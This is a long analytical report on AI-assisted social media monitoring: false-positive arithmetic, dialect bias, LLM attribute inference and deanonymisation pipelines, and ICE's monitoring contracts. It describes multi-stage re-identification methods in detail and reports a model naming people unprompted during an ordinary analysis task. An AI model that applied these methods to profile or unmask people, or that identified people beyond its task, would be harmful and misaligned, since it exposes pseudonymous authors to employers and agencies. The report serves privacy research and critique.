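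In the bus strike, someone who posted only three times about the picket might have received replies from 15 of the other 21 authors. A reply map would put that person at the centre, even though a tally of posts would rank them near the bottom. Working out each person's role used to take more effort. *The Role of Organizations in Networked Mobilization* (2025), another study of the Chilean movement, relied on two people to sort accounts by hand into leaders, student organisations, ordinary users and celebrities or other influential users. They checked profiles, organisations' websites and news articles. Language models are good at this kind of reading and sorting, so the labour is no longer much of an obstacle.

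Some research tries to identify whose message set off a reaction. In *C3T*, Rafiuddin and Sen (2026) trained a model to pick the earlier message that most plausibly drove the tone of a reply. On discussions of an event it had not seen in training, its first choice matched the human annotators' answer 36.2% of the time. The best general language model working from instructions alone reached 25.8%. Rafiuddin and Sen intend the model for studying how arguments escalate, and they warn that others could misuse it to target, blame or harass individual users. At the accuracy measured on the unseen event, such misuse would blame the wrong message almost two times out of three.

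### What a posting history reveals

A series of posts can show a person's routine, changes of mind and role in a group, whereas one post shows an opinion at one moment. In the sample table for the strike, author 0417's two posts reveal the bus route to a daughter's school and a plan to be at the depot gate. Twelve weeks of such posts could show when 0417 is usually free, and whether 0417 went from complaining about delays to organising the picket. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, warns that agencies can use compiled public posts to track people's movements, networks and associations.

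Researchers have built tools for reading histories in this way, often for good reasons. *LiFT* (2026) uses a language model to detect whether a person's latest post marks a change of stance or mood, given their posts in chronological order. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026), an entry in a research competition on mental health and social media, describes a pipeline that assesses a user's mental state in each post, estimates how often each state appears across the whole history, and looks for moments of change and recurring patterns. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, used a vote among three freely available models to identify the state in each post, and trained separate classifiers to find the moments of change. Tools like these might help a clinician notice a decline early, but an employer could use the same steps to watch for workers who are losing patience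 with the company.

Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) targeted individuals from the start in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*. Working at the British defence company QinetiQ in 2020 and 2021, they proposed converting each of a person's statements into an embedding and treating it as a noisy measurement of that person's "state of mind". A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from sensor data, combines each new measurement with a prediction from the earlier ones. The system alerts an analyst when the estimated probability of involvement in terrorism passes a threshold. They also suggest looking for people whose statements change before those of the rest of a group, who may be "key influencers". In the bus strike, this could pick out an organiser or someone who simply read the local news before the others.

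The tracker was demonstrated on quotations from Osama bin Laden. Once he had made some statements of the terrorist type, the estimate stayed high, even though his milder statements outnumbered them in the same period. In the data, terrorists made moderate statements 22% of the time, while people with moderate views never made terrorist ones, so a mild statement barely lowers the estimate and a severe one raises it sharply. That is sensible for bin Laden, but it means that one misread joke about burning down the depot could outweigh months of complaints about fares.

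A longer posting history also gives the system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and its errors are independent. A harmless author with one post has a 1% chance of being flagged, while one with 40 posts has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. The people who post most about a strike are therefore the most likely to be falsely flagged, whatever they say.

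Requiring several matches before an alert prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) describes a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and raises an alert at 15 matches. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. In a city of one million innocent people, the system would still flag about 226. The problem grows as data accumulate, because the threshold usually stays the same. In another example, a border system starts with 100 indicators, a 1% chance of matching each and an alert at five matches. If the number of indicators grows by 50% a year, the average innocent traveller will match five after about four years.

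### Why most flags for rare threats are wrong

The base rate is the share of people in a searched group who really have the trait that the operator is looking for. Suppose a monitor covers 1,000,000 authors, of whom 100 pose a real threat, so that the base rate is 0.01%. The detector catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False flags: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
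- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right, and the detector has still missed five of the threats. The false flags outnumber the correct ones because the harmless group is 9,999 times as large as the dangerous one. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a general formula for this share, the detector's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\dfrac{1}{LR}}$$

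Here $\pi$ is the base rate, and $LR$ is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the detector is to flag a real threat than a harmless person. In the example, $LR$ is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. For half of the flags to be right, $LR$ would have to be 9,999, so a detector that catches 95% of threats could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 10,500.

Existing tools for predicting violence fall far short of that. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of the risk scores that US courts use at about 2 to 6, and those scores draw on criminal records, which are much more informative about violence than posts about a bus strike. He also proves that recalibrating a score, so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, cannot solve the problem. Recalibration leaves people in the same order, so the score flags the same people at any given cut-off.

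Lane and colleagues tested such a detector on 839 quotations from 48 people. Human raters had put 28 of the quotations in the terrorist category. The system caught 97% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, or about 27 correct flags and 41 false ones. Most of its flags were therefore wrong, even though as many as one quotation in 30 was in the terrorist category. Applied to the million authors, the same rates would give 97 correct flags and 49,995 false ones. The test may also have been too easy, because politicians stood in for the general public.

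An operator can make false positives a worse problem by using a detector built for something common to find something rare. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a classifier designed to find abusive accounts, which made up roughly 5% of the total. Accounts connected with child sexual abuse offenders are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so with the same approach false positives would far outnumber correct matches.

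An operator who knows a monitor's error rates can still get an accurate total from a list that is 99% wrong. With the correction from *Perceive, Refine, Reason* described earlier, 10,094 × 0.0094 ÷ 0.95 gives 100, the true number of threats. But the correction does not identify which 95 names on the list are right.

### Whose posts the models misread

The 1% in that calculation is an average, and some groups get far more than their share of the false flags. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested how well models recognise emotion in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. They drew 875 tweets from a collection of 2.7 million posted in the Los Angeles area. Only African American annotators who speak the dialect decided the correct answers for tweets with many of its features.

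SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, labelled 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English as angry, and 60% of those in the dialect. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but compared with general American English tweets, it made them 2.8 times as often on dialect tweets and missed joy four times as often. Across the full collection, SpanEmo predicted more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only three annotators spoke the dialect. The team also counted an emotion as present even when a model gave it a very low score, which probably inflated SpanEmo's error rates. Even so, all four of the better models tested made the same kind of mistake.

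Evidence on newer models is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in the dialect, but a model could have this preference without labelling people as angry. For stance, the abstract of Dubreuil and colleagues' paper reports that models associate the dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, but its detailed results show very little dialect bias.

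Differences in wording can also exaggerate a gap between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one model wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, against at most 3.6% for other groups. When the researchers used the same sentences for every group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, so much of the gap came from the test sentences rather than the group they mentioned. That explanation does little for people whose ordinary wording sets off the model. In the same paper, another model misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, and a striker who repeats a threat to condemn it runs the same risk.

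Performance drops further outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that automated moderation works substantially better in English, and notes that most safety tests leave out posts that mix languages, as people in multilingual societies often do. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that two hate speech detection systems both flagged too many Greek texts compared with English and French ones. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites similar weakness in Bangla, Turkish and Marathi, and notes that small changes to the instructions can shift the results considerably.

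Sarcasm is hard to detect in any language because the words say the opposite of what the writer means. A monitor may label a driver pro-company for thanking management for its "generous" offer of nothing. *Sarc7* (2025) reports that language models generally classify sarcasm poorly, and *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that larger models do not reliably fix this. The survey also cites a benchmark on which models did worse on varieties of English from outside the traditional English-speaking countries, especially with sarcasm. Local conventions explain some of the difficulty. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian writers can signal sarcasm simply by switching from standard English to Pidgin, which the usual tests do not cover.

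Modest differences like these can grow when a system adds up many signals. In one of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, and residents of the second are four times as likely to match any given indicator by chance. If the system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three, it flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second, 23 times as many false alerts under the same threshold.

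### Can human analysts catch the errors?

The usual reply is that a flag only shows an analyst where to look. Lane and colleagues present their system this way, as a means for analysts to cover more material and set priorities. Computer security has the same debate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) argues that analysts should sift through extra false alarms rather than miss a real attack. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) counters that analysts must examine every false alarm, and that even a low error rate produces a huge number of them.

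In the million-author example, an analyst who spent five minutes on each of the 10,094 flags would need about 841 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, and five minutes is not long to judge whether a stranger is joking. An agency could manage that once, but if the monitor produced a new list of that size every week, the agency would need 21 full-time analysts to review them.

The analysts would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose they clear 95% of the harmless people and keep 95% of the real threats. That would leave about 90 real threats and 500 harmless people, so only 15% of the people still flagged after review would be real threats. Pollanen's formula applies to human judgment as much as to software. A 2021 internal review at the US Department of Homeland Security, quoted by the Brennan Center, found that staff who collected online posts to predict threats often gathered "information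 of limited value", including memes and hyperbole.

Even the 15% figure holds only if analysts and software make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely because both read the same words. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, the better models generally agreed more with annotators who did not speak the dialect than with those who did, and both the models and the outsiders reacted more strongly to profanity. A reviewer from outside the community may therefore confirm the model's errors about the people it misreads most. Review does not undo the intrusion either, because an analyst has to read the posts of 9,999 harmless people to clear them.

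A detector's flags are right far more often when analysts start with a reason to look at someone. The Brennan Center opposes broad monitoring but accepts that a specific and credible threat in a public post can be enough for the FBI to open an investigation once someone reports it. If the public had reported 2,000 accounts, including all 100 real threats, the same detector would flag 95 of the threats and 19 of the 1,900 harmless accounts, so 83% of its flags would be right. The true figure would be lower, because harmless posts that people report tend to look more threatening than other harmless posts. But even if the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless accounts, one flag in three would be right, compared with fewer than one in 100 when it searches everybody.

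## What language models can infer about the people who post

Someone who holds a monitor's posts can attempt attribute inference or re-identification. Attribute inference means working out a trait the author did not state, such as age, income or political leaning. Re-identification means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a named person, or to another account of the same person. In the bus-strike data, attribute inference might suggest that author 0417 is a nurse in her forties who lives near the number 12 route, while re-identification would produce her name.

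Inferring traits often leads to re-identification, because each one narrows the group of people the author could be. Suppose the city has 400,000 adults. If one in 20 lives near the number 12, one in 20 of those has a daughter at a school on the route, and one in 100 of those is a nurse, only ten people remain. Another clue that fits a tenth of them, such as working nights, would probably leave one person. Real traits are not independent, so the numbers would differ, but a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone.

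### Inferring traits from posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of attribute inference by language models. In one example, a commenter describes a bad intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. The commenter named no place, but GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, where hook turns are unusually common.

The researchers read 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours noting what they could work out about eight traits. Nine models then tried to reach the same answers from the comments. GPT-4 did best, with its first guess right 85.5% of the time and one of its first three right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2% and age at 78.3%. Unlike the models, the researchers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. They estimate that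 the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

These figures measure agreement with the researchers, who did not ask the users whether the answers were true. They also leave out every trait the researchers could not work out. The answer key had 1,066 entries, about two per profile out of a possible eight, and the comments came from forums where the researchers expected people to mention personal details. GPT-4 therefore nearly matched an attentive human reader on the traits such a reader can find, but this does not mean it could infer 85% of a random user's traits.

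The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that masks names, places, dates, ages and similar details. A tool of this kind deletes "Melbourne" but leaves indirect clues such as "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy from the masked comments, down from about 86%. Masking cut accuracy by 41 percentage points on the traits that people had found easiest to infer, because the writers had often stated them outright, but by less than eight points on the hardest traits.

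Later systems do not need a list of traits to look for. Du, Li and colleagues built AutoProfiler (*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, 2025), in which several copies of a language model divide the work of collecting a user's posts, extracting personal details and resolving contradictions. They ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each, and it produced about 86 details per person. In one example, it infers a user's height from a worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car.

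Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 of these details. They agreed with every detail the system had marked as confident, about 98% of the total. But they had no independent record of who the users were, so they could judge only whether the posts supported each inference.

A better check uses SynthPAI, a public collection of comments by invented people whose traits are known. Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler with a conventional tool that extracts personal details and with the 2023 method of giving GPT-4 all the comments at once:

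| Trait | Conventional extraction tool | GPT-4, 2023 method | AutoProfiler with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 67.4% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Occupation | 40.7% | 73.9% | 95.4% |
| Location | 29.5% | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Age | 21.2% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Income | 26.2% | 66.7% | 75.6% |

Most of the improvement over the conventional tool came simply from using a language model. Dividing up the work improved the results for occupation a good deal but barely changed those for sex. A profile cost about $0.59 and took 30 seconds, compared with about an hour for a person. Du and colleagues measured these figures on X accounts averaging 123 posts, so a long Reddit history would cost more.

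They also found that Reddit users who revealed sensitive things, such as illness or family trauma, tended to reveal less that could identify them, and fewer than 5% gave an explicit identifier such as a name. Many people seem to protect their pseudonyms with some care. But they have to judge which details could identify them, and few people would expect a detail such as a car's legroom to help do so.

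### Politics without political posts

An operator who deleted every political cluster to protect users would not hide their politics very well, according to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in one of two partisan forums. GPT-4o guessed each user's party from their posts on subjects other than politics.

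The scores are averages of the F1 scores for the two parties, and a coin toss would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit without political posts, and 0.750 and 0.829 with them, so leaving politics out made surprisingly little difference. On Debate.org, posts about religion were almost as informative as posts about politics, at 0.742, while posts about sport, music and fashion were less informative. Some of the useful words were names that have taken on political associations in the United States, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

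GPT-4o scored much lower on single texts. On Reddit, it scored 0.606 when it judged a user's non-political comments one forum at a time. Combining its guesses across forums and counting only those in which it was most confident raised the score to 0.799. A posting history is therefore much more sensitive than the individual posts in it. On single texts, GPT-4o also scored only modestly higher than conventional classifiers, at 0.647 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.624 against 0.579 on Reddit. But the classifiers needed training on labelled examples, whereas GPT-4o needed only an instruction.

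The test was easier than real use in one important way, because every user was a partisan of one side or the other, in roughly equal numbers, and the Reddit users had also won approval from fellow partisans. Most populations include many people who support neither party, and forcing a choice between the two mislabels them, as it does in stance detection.

### Starting from a username or a name

Some models can now look up social media accounts themselves. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only usernames on X. The 1,384 account owners had stated their age, gender, social class and politics in a 2018 survey, so the models' inferences could be checked against better data than most such tests have. GPT-4o was right more than half the time on every trait, and o3 on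 every trait except politics.

This result is probably less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers compared the models with random guessing among two to four very unequal options. One age group ran from 25 to 64, and the median survey participant was 33. The researchers also merged three of the survey's five social classes into "middle class". A program that always answered "25 to 64" and "middle class" might well have been right more than half the time too.

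The same study included 48 dummy accounts created by the researchers, and X suspended 21 of them. The models still answered questions about the suspended accounts, for which they had only a name and a picture, and were about as accurate on gender and politics as they were for the others. With so few accounts the comparison is only suggestive, but the models seem to have often guessed from names. An operator who receives only the answer "female, liberal" can't tell whether it was based on 300 posts or on a first name.

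In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their system even more to start with, a person's full name and employer or university. The system searched the public web and used each new fact to plan further searches. For 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, the best version found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3 a person. Human experts found about 15 facts per person, all of them correct. They cost more than the best version but were slightly faster, taking 18 minutes per person instead of 21. A version built on GPT-4o found about 70 facts in five minutes with nearly the same accuracy as the best version.

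Academics post an unusual amount about themselves online, so Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked the results. The system found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. From one volunteer's location tags and restaurant posts, it worked out a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post.

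This experiment shows how much more an operator can learn about an author whose name is known, not that a model can identify an anonymous one. If the bus company's contractor could name one person on the picket, a search of this kind might reveal that person's second job, partner's employer or court case for a few dollars more.

### Putting a name to an account

Du and colleagues tried by hand to identify Reddit users from their inferred traits. Out of 250 users, they took the ten whose profiles seemed most identifying and used the traits as search filters on LinkedIn. Each search left fewer than five candidates. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single person, whose age and language also fitted. Nobody confirmed this match with the user.

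Re-identification is much older than language models. In the best-known case, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had published without names and matched them to public profiles on IMDb, a film site. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the matching with language models. The researchers drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data, gave the model a few of one user's ratings with errors added to the star scores and dates, and asked it which user the ratings belonged to.

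With eight ratings, GPT-5 identified the right user 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% to 98.8% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's original method. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, the original method 56.0% to 60.2%, and Claude 4.5 53.3%. Only GPT-5 offered a real gain, and only when it had few ratings to work from. The larger change was in the work required. Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed a formula for this kind of data, whereas Ko and colleagues gave the models general instructions in plain English.

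The researchers also tested the model on web searches that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 with numbers in place of user names. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The model named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. Each of these identifications linked a name to years-old searches about matters such as illness, debt or family trouble.

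Models sometimes identify people when nobody has asked them to, which is perhaps the most awkward result for research teams. In a set of constructed cases, each with an anonymous record and a matching named one, Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 while doing an ordinary analysis task. If an analyst on the strike team asked for a summary of the picket's most active authors, and the same folder held other data with names, the response could include an author's name. The team could then accidentally break a promise not to infer anyone's identity.

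### Matching accounts on a large scale

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough tests on social media users. In one experiment, an agent with web access tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from their anonymised profiles. It correctly named 226 of them (67%). Ninety percent of the names it gave were right, so it must also have misidentified about 25 users. It gave no name for the rest. The experiment cost $1 to $4 per profile.

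The researchers built a separate system that matches large numbers of accounts in four stages. First, a model extracts the revealing details from each person's posts. The system then searches for the candidates whose details have the most similar embeddings. Next, a model reasons about that shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. Finally, the system estimates how likely each match is to be correct, so that the operator can discard the doubtful ones. The first two stages closely resemble what a discourse monitor does with posts, except that they compare people instead of topics.

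In the main matching test, the team looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, recall (the share of people correctly matched) was 0.1% for a method adapted from the Netflix study, 4.4% for embeddings alone and 45.1% for the full system. This gain is far bigger than the one Ko and colleagues found, probably because the older method needs structured data such as star ratings, and ordinary prose contains little of it.

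The system did much worse when people had written about only one subject. The team took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in a large film forum and in smaller ones, and tried to match each user's posts across the two using only their opinions of films. Recall was only 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision it was 8.5% overall, ranging from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. When the team split users' whole Reddit histories in two, with a year's gap between the halves, the system matched about a third of them at 99% precision. The number of posts and the range of subjects seem to matter more than the choice of platform.

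Success is likely to be lower against people who are trying to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, and the team removed the names and links before testing. People who are open about who they are probably write more freely about their jobs and cities, which makes them easier to find. The team acknowledges this and points out that nobody can check an answer about a user whose identity is unknown.

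The tests also mostly assumed that the right person was somewhere among the candidates. The team gives a formula for what happens otherwise:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + \pi \cdot FMR + (1-\pi)\cdot FPIR}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of people searched for who are among the candidates. $TPR$ is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and $FMR$ is the share whom it matches to the wrong person. $FPIR$ is the share of people who are not among the candidates for whom the system still produces a match.

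Suppose the bus company's contractor compares the 9,000 strike authors with a company staff list that includes 90 of them, or 1%. Suppose too that the system correctly matches 45% of those 90, matches 1% of them to the wrong colleague, and wrongly matches 1% of the other 8,910 authors to an employee. The contractor would get about 40 correct matches and 90 wrong ones, so only 31% of the matches would be right. If every author were on the staff list, 98% of the same system's matches would be right. This is the base-rate problem again, and each error attributes someone else's posts to an employee.

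An operator can demand more certainty and accept fewer matches. In a simulation where only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, a simpler version of the system still found at least 9% of those people at 90% precision. The researchers warn that estimates for such rare matches vary a lot, but the result suggests that a small group of very recognisable people can be identified even when the search fails for almost everyone else.

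### Newer models and real interviews

Models have improved since those tests. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested current ones on 822 invented interviews about using AI at work, each based on a real person who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. The five best configurations each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Two of the five used models that anyone can download and run, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so an operator does not need a model provider's permission.

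The models' own confidence ratings made these attacks more dangerous. For six of the configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence. Without web search, three of the downloadable models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees, apparently from what they had learned in training. When the right person appeared in a model's search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

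Wen and Li caution that the success rate of nearly half does not measure the risk to the general public. They wrote the interviews from facts on the subjects' own web pages, which guaranteed that the identifying facts were online. They also tested 1,250 real interviews with working people, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details, and found 43 matches that held up to checking, or 3.4%. That is probably an undercount, because it leaves out correct guesses that nobody could verify and because they used a smaller model for this part. But it is the better guide to what happens when someone runs a search on ordinary people. Even a few percent is a high rate for a researcher who has promised anonymity to 1,250 people, though it is low for an investigator with one target.

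### Cheaper more than cleverer

Lermen and colleagues mainly claim that models lower the cost of identifying people, not that they can find people whom nobody could have found before. A dedicated investigator could already have spent hours reading someone's posts, noting a city, a job and a conference, and searching for a person who matched. The agent does similar work in minutes for a few dollars. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Lermen suggests that people with pseudonymous accounts ask whether a team of clever investigators could work out who they are. If so, a model probably can too.

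Most of the evidence fits this view. GPT-4 nearly matched human readers in 2023 at a hundredth of the cost, GPT-5 barely beat the original Netflix method with eight ratings, and GPT-4o was only a little better than trained classifiers at judging a writer's politics from a single text. The main exceptions are GPT-5's result with two ratings and the 96 facts that Chen and colleagues' system found where experts found 15, but the experts might have found many more if someone had paid them to keep looking.

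A large enough fall in cost has much the same effect as a new ability. If an investigator needed three hours per person, trying to name all 9,000 strike authors would take about 13 years of full-time work, which no bus company would pay for. At $1 to $4 per person, the same attempt would cost $9,000 to $36,000, and trying to name only the 22 picket authors would cost $22 to $88. Most of the 9,000 attempts would probably fail, since the authors averaged fewer than seven strike posts each, but the company would not need most of them to succeed.

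Pseudonyms used to work partly because identifying the person behind one took so much time. Someone who wrote about an addiction under an invented name was safe from an employer or an insurer as long as neither had a reason to investigate the account. The posts often contained clues to the writer's identity, but nobody was going to spend an afternoon on each of thousands of strangers. People posting in 2015 relied on that, whether or not they thought about it, and many of their posts are still online.

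### What this means for stored posts

Deleting the username column does not make the posts anonymous, even if the operator also deletes the post URLs that lead back to accounts. The simplest way to identify an author requires no language model. Anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and may find the original post with the author's name. If that fails, perhaps because the author has deleted the account, the content of the posts can still suggest who wrote them.

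Masking names and places in posts gives only limited protection against identification. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of the interviews that at least one model had already identified. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and 85.3% of the interviewees were still identified by at least one model. The masking tool looks for names and places, but much of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering average accuracy to 34.2%. But this makes the data less useful for research, and some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and disregarded them.

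Replacing each username with a number, as in the strike team's table, has a more basic weakness, because the number still links each author's posts. Lee and colleagues' results on politics and the film-forum test both show how much more a model can infer when it can combine an author's posts. Deleting the numbers would leave mostly single posts, which reveal much less, but the team needs the numbers to count the authors in each topic.

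The risk also varies widely between authors. The picket's most prolific author is much easier to identify than the other 21, and is the person the bus company would most like to name. An average across the whole data set would hide this difference.

None of these methods works on the published chart, because it contains no posts. They work for the operator and any re-user who receives the posts with the usernames removed. A re-user can also wait for better models. On the same 143 interviews, before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, used web search to identify 42% of the subjects, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. A team that tests its data against today's models before releasing it learns little about how well the data will protect people from being identified in two years, and it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

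## What governments and contractors have done with such tools

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has hired a company to watch social media for threats against its staff. Its plans for the service include counting critical posts and finding out who wrote the ones it considers threatening. Separately, people probably based in China used ChatGPT to write sales text and fix code for a tool that would look for calls to protest.

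These cases are easy to overstate, because an agency can ask for something no vendor can supply or buy software its staff hardly use. Vendors also apply the label "AI-powered" to methods much older than language models. The table gives the furthest stage the evidence supports for each system.

| System | Furthest documented stage | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| ICE threat monitoring | Bought in 2020 and 2025, and in use | None known |
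| Talkwalker, a media monitoring tool, for US Customs and Border Protection | Bought in 2024 | "AI-powered", type unknown |
| Hootsuite's social listening software for ICE | Pilot project in 2025 | Unknown |
| ICE contract for locating people | Draft requirements in October 2025 | None known |
| "Qianyue" listening tool, linked to China | Code and sales text; use unconfirmed | Llama 3.1 8B, named in the code |
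| Social media "probe", linked to China | Design and sales text | Unknown |

### What ICE asked for

The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* revealed in February 2025 that ICE wanted a contractor to monitor social media for threats and for "negative" discussion of the agency. The request was nearly identical to one from 2020, which had led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence firm. Baio's *ICE plans to monitor social media for threats and negative comments* traces the new request to November 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The programme therefore began before the Trump administration's deportation campaign, although that campaign has given ICE many more online critics.

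ICE wrote in its statement of objectives that the contract was meant to protect its staff and buildings. It said that threats had increased over the previous two years, that many began on social media, and that people had gone on to attack its facilities and employees' homes. Any employer facing such threats would want to know if someone posted an officer's address next to one.

Some of the work fits this purpose closely. Every month, the contractor must search for whatever strangers could find online about senior officials, their spouses and their children, so that the officials can have it removed. The search is the same kind of profiling described in the previous section, but it is done for the benefit of the people profiled.

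Other parts describe a system for monitoring online discussion. ICE wanted the contractor to "monitor and analyze all social media activities" in real time, label sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and report by 11 a.m. every day on the volume of posts and how it had changed. The reports were to include the total number of negative references to ICE alongside the totals for threats against leaders, employees and facilities. The count of negative references would include posts that threaten nobody, such as one saying that Congress should abolish ICE.

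Once the contractor identifies a threat, it must try to find the author. The report on that person should give a full legal name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history, as far as public records allow. If the contractor can't establish all of this, ICE will accept a photograph, part of a name, a possible school, and possible relatives or associates. ICE also asked for facial recognition, psychological profiles, the content of deleted posts and a way to link one person's accounts on different platforms.

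Much therefore depends on who counts as a threat, and the document defines this broadly. The contractor should look for signs that someone might carry out a threat, including "empathy or affiliation" with a group that has violent tendencies. It should also identify people whose language could lead to violence, and search for anything that suggests a "potential disruption in ICE operations". If the bus company applied a similar standard to disruption of its own operations, it would flag the person who posted "Depot gate again tomorrow, bring coffee" about the strike.

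ICE limits the contractor to public material and bars it from getting around access restrictions or interacting with the people it monitors. Like Miller's distinction between open and intrusive collection, these rules address only how posts are collected, so the contractor may still build a dossier from them.

Some of the requirements may be unrealistic, so they shouldn't all be read as things ICE can now do. ICE wanted to know which websites a user had visited before making a threat, which public posts rarely reveal. The list of sites to monitor included StumbleUpon, which had closed in 2018, so parts of the text were probably years old.

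The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on December 1, 2026, on a revised work statement dated May 28, 2025. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the statement lists Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest, and calls for the contractor to track an individual user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

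Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told the Monitor that ICE appears to be using threats as "an excuse to go after people" whose opinions it dislikes. EPIC's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'* reprints his comment. The documents are consistent with a milder explanation, in which officials wanted warning of threats and added every other feature they could think of, though the people whose posts the contractor collects are exposed in either case.

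### What ICE bought

In June 2025, ICE's *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025) invited small businesses to explain in five pages how they could meet the requirements. Sixteen companies bid, and in September the agency chose Amivero, a Virginia firm. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, lists the order at up to $8,186,089 over three years and shows that ICE had committed $3.4 million by October 2025.

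The order continued an existing service on a larger scale. HigherGov lists the 2020 contract, which was extended to September 20, 2025, at up to $6,028,416. Amivero's order began two days after it ended. The old contract cost at most a little over $1 million a year, compared with about $2.7 million for the new order.

HigherGov also estimates that the work employs about 16 people full time. If each spent eight hours a day reading posts, at five minutes per post, together they could read about 1,500 a day. Joh and colleagues' immigration study found roughly 24,000 relevant posts a day on X alone. Sixteen people cannot monitor "all social media activities", so software must select which posts they see.

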